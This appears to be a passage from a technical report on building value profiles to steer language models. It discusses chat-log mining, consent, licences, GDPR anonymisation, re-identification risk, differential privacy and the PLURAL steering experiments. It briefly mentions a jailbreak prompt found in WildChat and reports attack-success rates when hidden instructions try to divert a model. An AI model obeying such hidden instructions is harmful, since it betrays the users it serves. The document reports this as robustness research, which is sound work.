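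Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values that users had stated. It found 2,483 different values, but 54.9 per cent of the subjective conversations contained none. The most common were authenticity (3.8 per cent of conversations), efficiency (2.6 per cent) and clarity (2.2 per cent).

Most of the top ten values are qualities of a piece of work. "Authenticity", for example, came up most often when people were creating marketing content, writing fiction or preparing job applications and other career materials, and wanting an advert to sound authentic doesn't show how someone wants to live.

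The results also depend on whether the prompt accepts implied values. The prompt for listing values accepted only explicit statements, and with it the model found values in 45.1 per cent of the subjective conversations. A second prompt, which classified how Claude had responded to the user's values, also accepted values that the user "strongly implies", and with it the model found values in 64.3 per cent of conversations. Part of the 19-point difference may be real values that the first prompt missed, but a developer can't easily tell how much.

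Huang and colleagues reported how often Claude itself expressed each value but didn't publish the conversations. Summaries like theirs can help a developer check whether synthetic requests raise realistic topics, but they can't supply individual profiles because they don't show which values occur together in one person.

### How often a value profile would matter

For *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, a steering study described in a later section, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) had GPT-4o-mini label a sample of 10,000 English opening requests from WildChat. In this rough count, the model classified 92 as requests for personal advice, and 23 of those (25 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 17 to 35 per cent) contained a value tension.

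Their definition of a tension comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged human values in a circle with four main groups: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. A request counted if it centrally involved at least two values from different groups, such as personal success and care for others.

In about a quarter of advice requests, the right answer may depend on which values the user puts first. Advice requests are rare in WildChat, so these make up only 0.23 per cent of all requests in the sample. The count probably misses some cases because it covers only advice requests in opening messages, and someone who wants help with a eulogy or a school policy may face a tension between values too. It may also include some cases where there is no real tension, because neighbouring groups in Schwartz's circle are partly compatible, and a person who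 cares about both adventure and achievement isn't necessarily torn between them.

The Claude.ai figures give a much higher estimate. If 44 per cent of conversations are subjective and 45.1 per cent of those contain a stated value, a value appears in about 20 per cent of all conversations. The two logs come from different services and years, but the estimates differ mainly because the higher one counts every wish for clarity or efficiency as a value. For profiles about family, faith or politics, the lower figure is probably more accurate.

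These rates limit how many relevant requests a developer can get from a log. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports 478,498 English conversations in the original WildChat. At 0.23 per cent, they would contain about 1,100 advice requests with a value tension, or between 700 and 1,700 allowing for sampling error. That would be enough for a good test set but far too few for training on hundreds of thousands of examples, so a developer would still have to generate most of the requests, modelling them on the real ones.

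### Turning a log into profiles

1. Filter the conversations and remove duplicates. The researchers behind *Invisible failures* kept the English WildChat conversations, excluded immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and then sampled 100,000. Copies need attention too. Zhao and colleagues found one jailbreak prompt, a text meant to get around a model's safety training, 3,903 times from only 211 users. A cap on conversations per user keeps a few people from dominating.

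2. Remove personal details. Zhao and colleagues used software that finds names, phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers in ten languages. Even so, *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that some personal and sensitive information remains in the data. Software of this kind can easily miss a phrase such as "the only vet in our village".

3. Link conversations by the same user where possible. WildChat replaces each IP address with a code that stays the same across conversations, but people change addresses and share them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) therefore treats results about individual users with caution. After cleaning, its version of WildChat-4.8M had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, or about 1.4 each.

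4. Separate lasting preferences from the needs of one task. A preference is more likely to last if the user states it as a general rule, or if it recurs in unrelated conversations. Setting matters as well. *Value Faces* (2026) infers values from people's message histories, and in its example a user shows a much stronger concern for achievement with an advisor than with friends or family.

5. Write the profile with a quotation as evidence for each line. A simple program can check that the quotation appears word for word in one of the user's own messages, and not in the model's replies. The quotations should stay out of the released profile because they could identify the user.

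6. Cluster the requests by topic. Zheng and colleagues took user prompts from 100,000 English conversations, dropped very short and very long ones, and turned the rest into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. They sorted these into 20 clusters and had GPT-4 summarise the 100 prompts nearest the centre of each. Two clusters contained many prompts built on the same template, probably submitted by scripts, so clustering also catches duplicates that a text comparison misses.

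7. Resample to fit the intended use, weighting topic clusters in the same way as census cells. If career advice makes up 2 per cent of the log but the developer expects 10 per cent in the product, those requests get a weight of 5. The expected shares should come from the product's own traffic or a pilot.

### One log, with a supported and an over-read preference

In this invented example, a log links three conversations to one user. In the first, she says she has a job offer in another city while her father is recovering from a stroke, and she asks what to do. She adds, "Start with the risks. I always want those first." In the second, she asks for a cover letter that is "formal and under 200 words". In the third, she pastes an article for a parish newsletter and asks for a proofread. The article includes the sentence "Family comes before ambition."

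A generator might propose four lines for her profile:

| Proposed line | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to hear risks before benefits | "I always want those first" | Keep, as she states it as a general rule |
| Prefers short, formal answers | "formal and under 200 words" | Leave out, as this describes the letter |
| Puts family before her career | The question about her father, and the article | Leave out as over-read |
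| Is religious | The parish newsletter | Leave out as over-read |

The two conversations that seem to support the third line are weak evidence for it. She asked about the job because she hadn't decided, and somebody else may have written the article. If the line went into her profile, the preferred response in training would probably be to tell her to turn the job down, based on a priority she never expressed.

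Huang and colleagues' prompt guards against both mistakes by instructing the model not to count questions on value-laden topics that express no judgment, or texts that users want edited but didn't write themselves. In one of their examples, a user choosing between a resort and a campground for a family reunion wants everyone to come, to strengthen the family's bonds. "Family bonds" counts as a value, but "economic inclusivity" doesn't, although the user alludes to the cost.

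One line of the profile remains: "This user wants to hear the risks of an option before its benefits." That is not much to get from three conversations, and many users in a public log will provide even less. A developer who needs more detail can pair the user's question about the job with the values of various survey respondents. The request and the values are both real, but they belong to different people, and the dataset's documentation should make this clear.

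### Real prompts compared with synthetic ones

Synthetic requests tend to be tidier than real ones. In one of Poole and Jahanbakhsh's generated scenarios, a festival planner weighs a spectacular water-sports show against the seagrass and seabirds it could disturb, sets out both sides at length and asks what matters most. Zhao and colleagues quote a WildChat user who asked whether it is wrong to feel depressed and, in the next message, asked for website code. A model trained only on synthetic requests may not recognise the value question in a conversation like this, but that would need to be tested.

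Zhao and colleagues tested how well one dataset covers another. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2 7B on each of several datasets and measured how well it predicted the opening prompts in the others. On each of two human-written collections, the copy trained on WildChat was second only to the copy trained on that collection. It also came close to the best score on Alpaca, which has model-written prompts. WildChat's user messages average 296 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 20 for Alpaca's. But Alpaca is an early synthetic dataset, and the test did not involve values.

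Mu and colleagues compared two training mixtures for following system prompts. The one that included RealGuardrails gave modest but consistent improvements over a mixture with generic prompts such as "You are an AI assistant", and DPO on top of it gave large ones on some tests. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to complete tasks while hidden instructions tried to divert it:

| | User's task completed | Attack succeeded |
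|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 24.9% | 4.2% |
| After training on the better mixture | 31.8% | 0.9% |
| After DPO as well | 28.2% | 0% |

This result can't be credited to real prompts. Only about 18,500 of the mixture's 151,000 examples came from RealGuardrails, while 20,000 came from the synthetic Multifaceted Collection and others trained the model to resist attacks. Even the RealGuardrails examples are only partly real, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the user messages and GPT-4o wrote the responses.

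Results from Zheng and colleagues suggest that real prompts don't make up for poor responses. The team trained one model on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and another on 39,000 conversations with weaker open models that users had voted for. The first scored 6.03 out of 10 on a general chat benchmark and the second 5.86, although real people had written the prompts in both sets. The team proposes keeping the best prompts and generating new responses with a stronger model.

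None of these experiments compares real and synthetic value profiles with everything else held equal. A proper test would take equal numbers of real and generated requests on the same topics, attach the same survey-based profiles, and use one generator for all the responses. The developer would then train one copy of a model on each set and test both on new requests from real users, who would judge the answers themselves. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested only on synthetic scenarios and left naturalistic advice requests to future work. For now, the case for real prompts is that they are plausibly closer to what a deployed model will receive, which is a good reason to use them at least for testing.

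### Who is missing from logs

Chat logs most obviously leave out people who don't use chatbots. Among those who do, the public logs over-represent people who found a particular free website or chose to share a chat. *AI Fiction in the Wild* reports that heavy users dominate WildChat more than they dominate a random sample of logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

WildChat is also geographically uneven. The United States accounts for 22 per cent of it, Russia for 16 per cent and China for 10 per cent, while India isn't among the nine countries and territories listed as having the largest shares. Many analyses keep only the English conversations and so discard more than half of the log.

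Private subjects are even harder to cover. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) starts with 553 transcripts that people donated from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, where conversations are often personal. The donors chose what to share, and only 145 transcripts remained after the researchers removed very short ones and role-play unrelated to the user's real identity. For system prompts, RealGuardrails covers public assistants but not the internal prompts of banks, hospitals or schools.

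Survey weights can't correct most of this. WildChat records a rough location but not age, education or religion, so a developer can adjust the mix of countries and languages but can't check whether, say, older or devout users are missing.

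## Consent, licences and the risk of re-identification

People have an interest in how developers use their survey answers, chats and posts. A developer has to check whether the person agreed to the use, whether the licence allows it, and whether anyone can identify the person from the result. These checks are separate because a participant may have agreed to publication and still be easy to identify, and a licence may permit a use that the person has never heard of.

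### What people agreed to

PRISM's participants received the fullest explanation. Kirk and colleagues told them that the study was about people's preferences for AI behaviour and that the team would store their answers under a numeric ID and release them publicly for future research. The consent form also listed the information that might identify them (demographics and short written answers) and gave them 14 days to withdraw their data.

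The form describes the use as research, while the dataset's terms also let people develop AI systems with the data. Participants may not have expected a company to train a product on their statements. The terms are more generous than the form in one respect, because the researchers promise to remove any participant who asks, within 30 days of verifying their identity. But this doesn't delete profiles that developers have already made from the data. To delete those, a developer would need to keep a list linking each profile to a participant ID, which makes the profiles easier to trace.

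World Values Survey interviewers introduce the survey as a global study of what people value in life and promise to treat answers as strictly confidential. Most respondents answered before ChatGPT existed, so they can't have had in mind that their answers would be used to build synthetic value profiles. A developer can still keep the promise by making sure nobody can identify the respondent behind a profile.

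WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations published, which is closer to the eventual use, but they couldn't consent for other people they discussed. For example, a user might ask for advice about her father's stroke or a colleague's drinking.

The Bluesky users whose posts *Synthia* uses weren't part of any study. *Synthia* draws on Bluesky because the network's terms permit redistribution, which answers the question about licences but not the one about consent. People who post in public expect strangers to read their posts, but few expect a model to combine two years of them into a first-person life story.

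### Religion, politics and the GDPR

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to data whose exposure can bring discrimination or persecution. This special category includes data revealing political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, ethnic origin, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. A developer may process such data only under an exception, such as when the person has given explicit consent, when the person has clearly made the data public, or when the processing is for research under a law that protects the people studied.

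Most value profiles contain such data. The line "Religion is not important to this user", from the profile built earlier from one respondent's row, reveals a belief just as much as a line about daily prayer would. The exception for public information may cover a Bluesky user's statement that she is a Methodist, but it is much less likely to cover a generator's guess about her religion based on what she does on Sundays.

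Anonymous data fall outside the GDPR. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data are anonymous if they don't relate to a person, or if that person can't be identified by any means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it doesn't have to be zero.

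Whether data are personal can depend on who holds them. A research team that keeps its interviewees' names holds personal data, while an independent institute that receives only the coded answers may not. The data are also personal for a company that runs a generator on the team's behalf. For a public download, a developer has to consider everyone who might obtain the file, including people unusually good at tracing others, such as investigative journalists.

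The draft sets three tests:

- **No record isolation:** no combination of details belongs to only one person in the data.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match a record to other data about the same person.
- **No inference:** nobody can use the data to learn something meaningful about one person that general knowledge of the population wouldn't have told them.

A dataset that passes all three tests is safely anonymous. One that fails any of them needs a closer check of whether anyone could single people out. Value profiles will nearly always fail the first test, because a dozen questions with three options each allow 531,441 combinations of answers. The second test is easier to pass. According to the EDPB, answers to an opinion survey are likely to pass it if they come without demographic data that might identify someone. This is a strong reason to leave demographics out of the released profile.

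PRISM's terms forbid users to re-identify participants, but the EDPB doesn't count a contractual ban as a legal prohibition and accepts it only as a supplement to technical protection. Recipients who promise to anonymise the data later must still comply with Article 9, because anonymising is itself a use of personal data. It needs a legal basis and an exception under that article, although it can often rely on those used for the original study.

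These rules may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, information would no longer be personal data for a company that lacks reasonable means of identifying the person. A new article would also confirm that companies may rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent, to train AI systems on personal data.

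The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that they would keep the current definition of personal data and add an article on when pseudonymised data (records with a code in place of a name) count as personal. They would also add safeguards for sensitive data used to develop AI.

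The privacy group noyb reads the text very differently. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports noyb's view that the AI article would presume companies have an overriding legitimate interest, and that many pseudonymous records would fall outside the law. The disagreement about the definition may be smaller than it looks, because its wording can stay the same while the new article changes which records it covers.

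None of this is law yet. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin only once the European Parliament has its own position. Until the EU adopts a final text, the existing GDPR applies. Its Article 9 exceptions don't include legitimate interest, so that basis alone can't justify training on data about people's religion or politics. A second EDPB draft, on scraping public information for AI training, also matters for projects like *Synthia*. Both drafts were open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Captain Compliance's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks*.

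### What the licences allow

| Data | Main terms |
|---|---|
| World Values Survey files | Non-profit use only; cite the survey; don't redistribute the data files |
| US public-use census files | No copyright within the United States, as a government work |
| PRISM, text by participants | Any use, including commercial use, with credit (CC BY 4.0) |
| PRISM, text by models | Non-commercial use with credit (CC BY-NC 4.0), plus each model provider's own terms |
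| Nemotron-Personas-USA | Any use, including commercial use, with credit (CC BY 4.0) |

Census files from other countries often have stricter conditions than US files, such as a promise not to identify anyone or a ban on commercial use. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) has the simplest terms for a company, since one permissive licence covers the whole dataset.

PRISM's split licence is awkward for training because every preference pair includes model responses, which are under non-commercial terms. A company could keep the prompts and the participants' statements of their values and generate new responses, but it would lose the participants' choices between responses, which are the most valuable part of the data. PRISM's ban on re-identification also forbids combining sources to infer "sensitive information" about participants. A developer who asks a generator to infer a participant's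 unstated politics may be breaking this rule.

The World Values Survey limits its data to non-profit purposes. This limit covers use as well as publication, so a company needs permission even if the profiles never leave its servers. A university that builds profiles from the files and releases them for commercial use would be granting a right it doesn't have.

It is also unclear whether releasing a profile derived from one respondent counts as redistribution. The conditions forbid redistributing "the data files themselves" and don't mention texts derived from them. On a narrow reading, a profile in prose isn't a data file, just as a published table of results isn't. On a broader reading, releasing a text counts as redistribution if a reader can rebuild the file from it.

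A sensible test of whether publishing profiles amounts to redistributing the survey is whether a simple program could turn them back into rows. If each answer has its own template sentence, as in EVALUESTEER, a program could recover much of the record, and thousands of such profiles would be close to a copy of the survey. A five-line profile that merges some answers and omits most of the others can't be reversed this way, so there is a much stronger case that publishing it isn't redistribution. This is an interpretation of the survey's conditions, so a developer should ask the survey's association before publishing. The developer could instead publish the conversion code with a list of respondent numbers, so that users can download the file under its own conditions and build the profiles themselves.

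### Unique in a sample, shared in a population

Suppose a dataset records sex, single year of age over a range of 70 years, 50 regions, 8 education levels, 40 occupations and 8 religions. The number of possible combinations is

$$2 \times 70 \times 50 \times 8 \times 40 \times 8 = 17{,}920{,}000$$

If the 1,500 or so respondents of a national survey were spread evenly over these combinations, the chance that at least two of them shared one would be only 6 per cent. Real people cluster in common combinations. Even if that made each pair 50 times as likely to match, only about three pairs would match, and more than 99 per cent of respondents would be unique in the sample.

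This doesn't mean that anyone can find them. In a country with 40 million adults, the survey has interviewed about one adult in 27,000, and other people with the same details may simply not have been asked. If *p* is the chance that a random adult has a given combination and *N* is the number of adults, the chance that nobody else in the country has it is roughly

$$(1-p)^{N-1} \approx e^{-Np}$$

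| Other adults one would expect to share the combination | Chance that the respondent is unique in the country |
|---|---|
| 100 | Practically zero |
| 2.2 (the average here, with an even spread) | 11% |
| 0.1 | 90% |

A 34-year-old primary school teacher in the largest region, with a degree and no religion, probably has the same details as many other people. Someone with a complete population register could not tell which of them she was. A 71-year-old Buddhist shipwright in a small region may well be the only person there with those details.

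The protection disappears when someone knows that the target took part. A colleague who heard the shipwright or the teacher talk about the interview only needs to find the one matching record in the sample. This matters for PRISM, which has four Sikh participants. There are many Sikhs in Britain and elsewhere, but a friend who knows that a particular Sikh took part has at most four records to check.

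More detail also weakens the protection. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, estimated how likely a matching record is to belong to the target when the dataset is only a sample. They concluded that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98 per cent of Americans. In the formula, each added attribute makes *p* smaller, until *Np* is far below 1 for nearly everyone. The estimate assumes a reliable source of those 15 attributes, which few outsiders have.

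### What people reveal in their own words

Free text is riskier than coded survey answers, because people mention their workplaces, towns and families without being asked. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues used language models to link pseudonymous accounts and interview transcripts to other information online. In the best of their tests, the models found well over half of the correct matches with few false ones, while older automatic methods found almost none. Many of these people had written a lot online, so the results are weaker evidence about someone whose only trace is a survey answer.

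Automatic checks can miss identifying details in PRISM, as they can in chat logs. Kirk and colleagues used software to look for phone numbers and email addresses. It flagged 167 texts by participants, and manual review found no personal information in any of them. The researchers describe the conversations as highly personal and acknowledge that some risk of identification remains.

The EDPB expects AI agents to make identification even easier, and recommends that data holders periodically reassess whether their data are anonymous. Data that were anonymous can become personal again. Developers can act on a new assessment if they share data only on request, but they can't recall copies of a public download.

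### What each safeguard costs in fidelity

Leaving demographics out of the released profile is the easiest protection, since a model doesn't need a user's age or region to follow their stated values. Outsiders can then no longer check from the profiles whether the pool represents each group, but the developer can publish demographic totals for the pool separately.

If the developer has to keep some demographics, it can use coarser categories. Two sexes, seven ten-year age bands, 5 regions, 3 education levels, 8 occupational groups and 4 religions give 6,720 combinations. If adults were spread evenly across these, 80 per cent of 1,500 respondents would still be unique in the sample, but about 6,000 adults in the country would share each combination. Broad age bands lose little detail about values, which usually change gradually with age, but broad religious categories lose more. Kirk and colleagues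 warn that "Other" has limited real-world meaning as a category. In their ethnicity data, for example, it includes both Indigenous people and people who identify as Arab.

Suppression removes the records that remain too rare. A common rule keeps a combination of attributes only if at least five records share it, which allows at most 300 combinations among 1,500 respondents. The removed records come from minorities, and if a whole group is removed, a model trained on the pool has no data on that group's values.

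A developer can also protect respondents by mixing them, taking the lines about religion from one person and those about politics from another of the same sex, age group and region, so that no profile describes a real person. But religion and politics then become unrelated within each group, and the unexpected combinations that made individual survey records worth using are lost. Averaging respondents is no better, because the average of five unrelated people's answers varies only 45 per cent as much as individual answers do (the standard deviation is divided by the square root of five). Averaging people with similar answers keeps more of the spread, but the result is also closer to each person's own answers, which weakens the protection.

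Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ only in whether one person's record is present. A procedure *M* that adds random noise to its output is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outputs *S*,

$$P[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]$$

With ε = 1, no result is more than 2.7 times as likely with a given person's record as without it, so the output reveals little about whether they took part or what they answered. For a simple count, a developer can get this guarantee by adding noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 people. The table shows what this means for 1,500 respondents and a total ε of 1.

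| What the developer releases | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Answers to one question | 0.09 percentage points per answer |
| Answers to 100 questions, released separately | 9.4 percentage points per answer |
| The table with 6,720 combinations | 1.4 people per cell, where the average cell has 0.22 |

The second row is much worse than the first because the questions share the guarantee, so each gets an ε of only 0.01. More efficient accounting for the noise reduces this error, but the third row is harder to improve. Differential privacy adds little error to a few totals and far more to combinations.

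The guarantee also covers anything a generator writes from the noisy totals alone, but it no longer holds if the generator also reads a respondent's row.

### Do fully synthetic profiles carry no risk?

NVIDIA says its US personas carry no re-identification risk because they are fully synthetic and based on aggregate statistics. The use of aggregate statistics is the stronger reason. A synthetic profile can be based on national totals, the results of one small survey or a single person's record, and the risk varies greatly between these sources.

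The EDPB suggests a test that resembles the definition of differential privacy. A developer removes one person from the source data, rebuilds the output and checks whether an outsider could still draw the same conclusion about that person. If so, the conclusion comes from general knowledge about similar people; if not, it comes from the person's own data.

The Nemotron demographics should pass easily, since removing one American hardly changes a national table. Two smaller risks remain. The set contains about 970,000 different full names, and some will match real people, perhaps in the same town. A matching record holds no information about the real person, but a reader could believe that its invented illness or belief is theirs. A developer can remove this risk by deleting the names. The language model that wrote the descriptions may also have repeated details of real lives from its training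 data. NVIDIA's announcement reports no test for either risk.

Totals are less safe when the group is small. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and an internal report shows that five of them together earn €480,000. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. A developer could expose a respondent's answers in the same way by publishing value totals for a small group before and after that person withdraws.

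*Synthia*'s personas fail the test, because removing a user's posts would also remove the story based on them. The posts supported most of the claims in the stories, so much of the text paraphrases a real person's life. The researchers removed identifiers from the posts, but they also released the network of who follows whom. If the original follow lists are still visible on Bluesky, someone could look for the same pattern there and identify the users behind the personas.

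A profile written from one survey respondent's row still describes a real person, even if a generator chose every word. Its safety depends on whether anyone can link it to a name, which is unlikely if it contains only a few broad values and no demographics.

To check for copying in a larger pool, a developer can withhold some respondents' data from the generator, then measure how close the synthetic profiles come to those respondents and to the ones whose data was used. If the profiles are clearly closer to the respondents whose data was used, the generator is reproducing individuals. Even if the average result is good, the developer should also check the respondents with the most unusual answers one by one, because under the EDPB's draft a method of identification counts as successful even if it works on only one person.

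## Testing whether survey-grounded training improves steerability

Survey data take effort to license, convert and protect, so developers need to know whether training on them makes a model follow value profiles better. Existing experiments address parts of this question.

### The comparison a developer needs

The developer builds two training sets with the same generator, topics and number of preference pairs, then trains a copy of one model on each in the same way. The values in one set come from survey respondents, while the generator invents the values in the other. The developer then gives both copies the profiles of people who appear in neither set, and those people judge the copies' answers.

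Two more training sets would show which feature of the real data matters. For the first, the generator guesses each respondent's answers from their demographics. For the second, the developer shuffles the real answers to each question among respondents from the same country, which keeps the national shares but breaks up each person's combination of answers. If the shuffled set works as well as the real records, published national tables would be enough.

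The score also has to separate following a profile from giving better answers in general. Let *A*<sub>own</sub> be the share of a person's choices that the model matches when it has that person's profile, and *A*<sub>swap</sub> the share it matches when it has somebody else's. The gain from steering is

$$G = A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{swap}}$$

Suppose training raises the first figure from 60 to 70 per cent and the second from 50 to 60. The answers have improved, but *G* is still 10 points, so the model is no more steerable than before.

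If people prefer one model's answers to another's 55 per cent of the time, a study needs about 780 independent human judgements to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that preference. Repeated judgements by the same person add less information than judgements by different people.

### How PLURAL turns answers into training pairs

Agarwal and colleagues came closest to this comparison with PLURAL, which they generated from the joint EVS/WVS file. They began by putting items that interviewers ask together back into 59 question groups. They then sorted the groups using a distinction from the psychologist Milton Rokeach:

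- Prescriptive beliefs concern how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing.
- Descriptive beliefs concern how the world is, such as whether elections are fair.
- Primitive beliefs are basic convictions about oneself and the universe, such as belief in God.

The team kept only prescriptive groups, because the others don't imply what an AI should recommend. Two researchers classified the groups independently and agreed on 79.7 per cent of them. They kept the 35 groups that at least one of them had marked as prescriptive and added 6 more after discussion, for a total of 41. This filter makes sense for dilemmas, but it can remove context. Someone's belief in God, for example, may affect the advice they want about marriage or grief.

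The researchers drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, stratifying by sex, four age bands and three education levels. In their simulations, a sample of this size was nearly always within 5 points of the country's true mix on those three attributes, measured by total variation distance. Estimates of opinion are less precise, with a margin of error of up to about 10 points for the share of people who hold a given view.

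For each respondent and question group, a model was given the person's demographics, the questions and the person's answers, and it wrote five dilemmas, each with a preferred and a rejected response. It was instructed to take sides. In a second step, a model expanded each short response into a fuller answer with the same position. The software chose the model at random from GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2, and all the text is in English. Five pairs for each of 41 groups and 2,000 respondents make 410,000 pairs, fewer than the roughly 500,000 that Agarwal and colleagues report.

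The researchers read 50 of the pairs and found that 98 per cent matched the direction of the respondent's answers. A few had implausible details, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to guess which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89.4 per cent of the time using the survey answers and 78.0 per cent using the generated responses, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The conversion to text therefore preserved most of the information about country.

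### The GLOBE measure of national culture

Agarwal and colleagues tested the trained models using a different source of national values, the GLOBE project. GLOBE surveyed more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies and scored each society on nine dimensions. These include performance orientation (how far a society rewards achievement), power distance (how far people accept unequal power), in-group collectivism (loyalty to family and similar groups) and gender egalitarianism.

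Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-GLOBE*, adapted this framework to compare Chinese and American language models. Their benchmark has 100 open-ended dilemmas for each dimension. One, for example, might ask whether to pay bonuses by merit or equally. A judge model places each answer on a scale from 1 to 7, where a high score means more of the dimension, not a better answer. If *m*<sub>d</sub> is a model's average score on dimension *d* and *g*<sub>d</sub> is the country's GLOBE score, the error is

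$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{d=1}^{9}\left|m_d - g_d\right|$$

Using GLOBE strengthens the design, because a model can't do well just by memorising answers to the training survey. But GLOBE surveyed middle managers, who aren't a cross-section of a country. Its scores also come from questionnaires, while the model's scores come from a judge who read its advice, so a 5 on one may not mean the same as a 5 on the other. GLOBE asked managers both how their society is and how it should be, so anyone who uses it as a target should state which scores they chose.

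### Results in five countries

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, using DPO on about 17,400 to 18,900 pairs per country. They compared the fine-tuned models with the original model and three other methods.

| Method | Error compared with the untrained model |
|---|---|
| State the user's country in the prompt | 1.4 to 6.3% lower, not significant |
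| Give the country's nine GLOBE scores in the prompt | Inconsistent, often no better |
| DPO on Community Alignment | Moderately lower in India, no gain in Brazil |
| DPO on PLURAL | 15.7% lower (Japan) to 27.7% lower (India), significant in all five countries |

The result in the second row is surprising because that prompt contained the scores the researchers were testing against. A small model apparently can't turn a score for "future orientation" into advice about a dilemma.

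Training on PLURAL also worked better than training on Community Alignment, even though Community Alignment supplied more pairs (53,988 for India and 32,648 for Brazil) and real people had chosen the responses. But PLURAL and the test both consist of dilemmas with decisive advice, whereas Community Alignment comes from ordinary conversations in several languages, so the result doesn't show that survey answers are better training data than people's choices.

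The gains depended on the base model. On two Qwen models, training on the Brazilian pairs reduced the error by only 6.7 and 6.0 per cent, though the researchers hadn't adjusted the training settings for either.

### The matched comparison for India

To test whether the grounding itself helps, Agarwal and colleagues selected about 1,300 PersonaHub personas whose text contained "india" and ran them through the same generators and two stages. They then trained separately on about 5,000 of the resulting pairs and on 5,000 PLURAL pairs.

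| Training data for India | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | |
| PersonaHub, about 5,000 pairs | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| PLURAL, 5,000 pairs | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| PLURAL, all Indian pairs | 0.943 | −27.7% |

With equal amounts of data, survey grounding reduced the error by more than twice as much as PersonaHub did, even though PersonaHub covered many more people than the 100 respondents behind the PLURAL pairs.

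The comparison changed more than the source of the values, though. PLURAL's generators started from survey questions about work, family, politics and morality, while the PersonaHub versions seem to have started from only a persona, so some of the advantage may come from more relevant topics. Giving the PersonaHub generator the same survey questions and letting it invent the answers would remove this difference. Some of the personas may also not have been Indian, because a plain search for "india" would match "Indiana" and "American Indian".

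India was also an easier target than Brazil. Agarwal and colleagues note that India is closer to the global average, so a model can get closer to India just by becoming more average.

### How much of the gain is specific to a country

The trained models turned out to be very similar to each other. The GLOBE profiles of the five countries differ by 0.494 on average, using the same nine-dimension measure, but the five models differ by only 0.089. They kept about 18 per cent of the variation between countries. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the preferred responses and ignores the rejected ones, the figure rose to 23 per cent after one pass through the data and 30 per cent after two. The PLURAL data therefore contain more variation than DPO preserved. (Loss of spread within a country is a separate problem.)

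The India model's error fell by 0.36, so training must have moved its scores by at least that much on average. Since the five models ended up only 0.089 apart, most of that movement must have been common to all of them. If the India model is about that far from the others, a model trained on respondents from one of the other four countries would miss India's profile by at most 1.03, which is still 21 per cent less than the untrained model's error.

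A shared shift can be useful, because all five countries may differ from the untrained model in the same direction, but it is not steering towards India. It also makes the PersonaHub result harder to interpret, since training on survey data from Zimbabwe or Japan might bring a model closer to India than training on invented Indian personas does. That comparison isn't exact, because the country models had more than three times as many training pairs as the PersonaHub model. Scoring every trained model against every country's profile would separate the shared shift from the country-specific one, as *G* does for individuals.

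### What the human evaluators saw

Agarwal and colleagues also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan. Each person saw ten dilemmas, each with two answers, and chose the answer more typical of values commonly held in their country. The table shows the estimated probability that they chose the PLURAL model's answer.

| | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the untrained model | 0.72 | 0.58 (not significant) | 0.71 | 0.66 |
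| Against Community Alignment | 0.62 | 0.52 (not significant) | Not tested | 0.57 (not significant) |

The evaluators confirmed the advantage over the untrained model in two of the three countries. Against Community Alignment, they confirmed it only in India. In Brazil, 40 people made about 400 judgements comparing it with the untrained model, and a probability of 0.58 would have been clearly significant if those judgements had been independent. But the same people and dilemmas recur, so a repeat would need more people and more dilemmas, not just more ratings from each person.

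The researchers used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, so the dilemmas weren't typical. This selection doesn't favour either model, because a higher score isn't a better one, but it makes the difference between them easier to see. On an ordinary question, the two models' answers might be almost the same.

GPT-5 Mini, one of the three generators, also produced the automatic scores. It may infer the values in PLURAL-style text more confidently than a person would. Agarwal and colleagues found very high agreement between its scores and those of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-v3.2, but GPT-5.2 comes from the same company and DeepSeek-v3.2 was another of the generators. The worry is smaller because the judge placed answers on a scale rather than choosing a winner, and because the human evaluators broadly agreed with the result.

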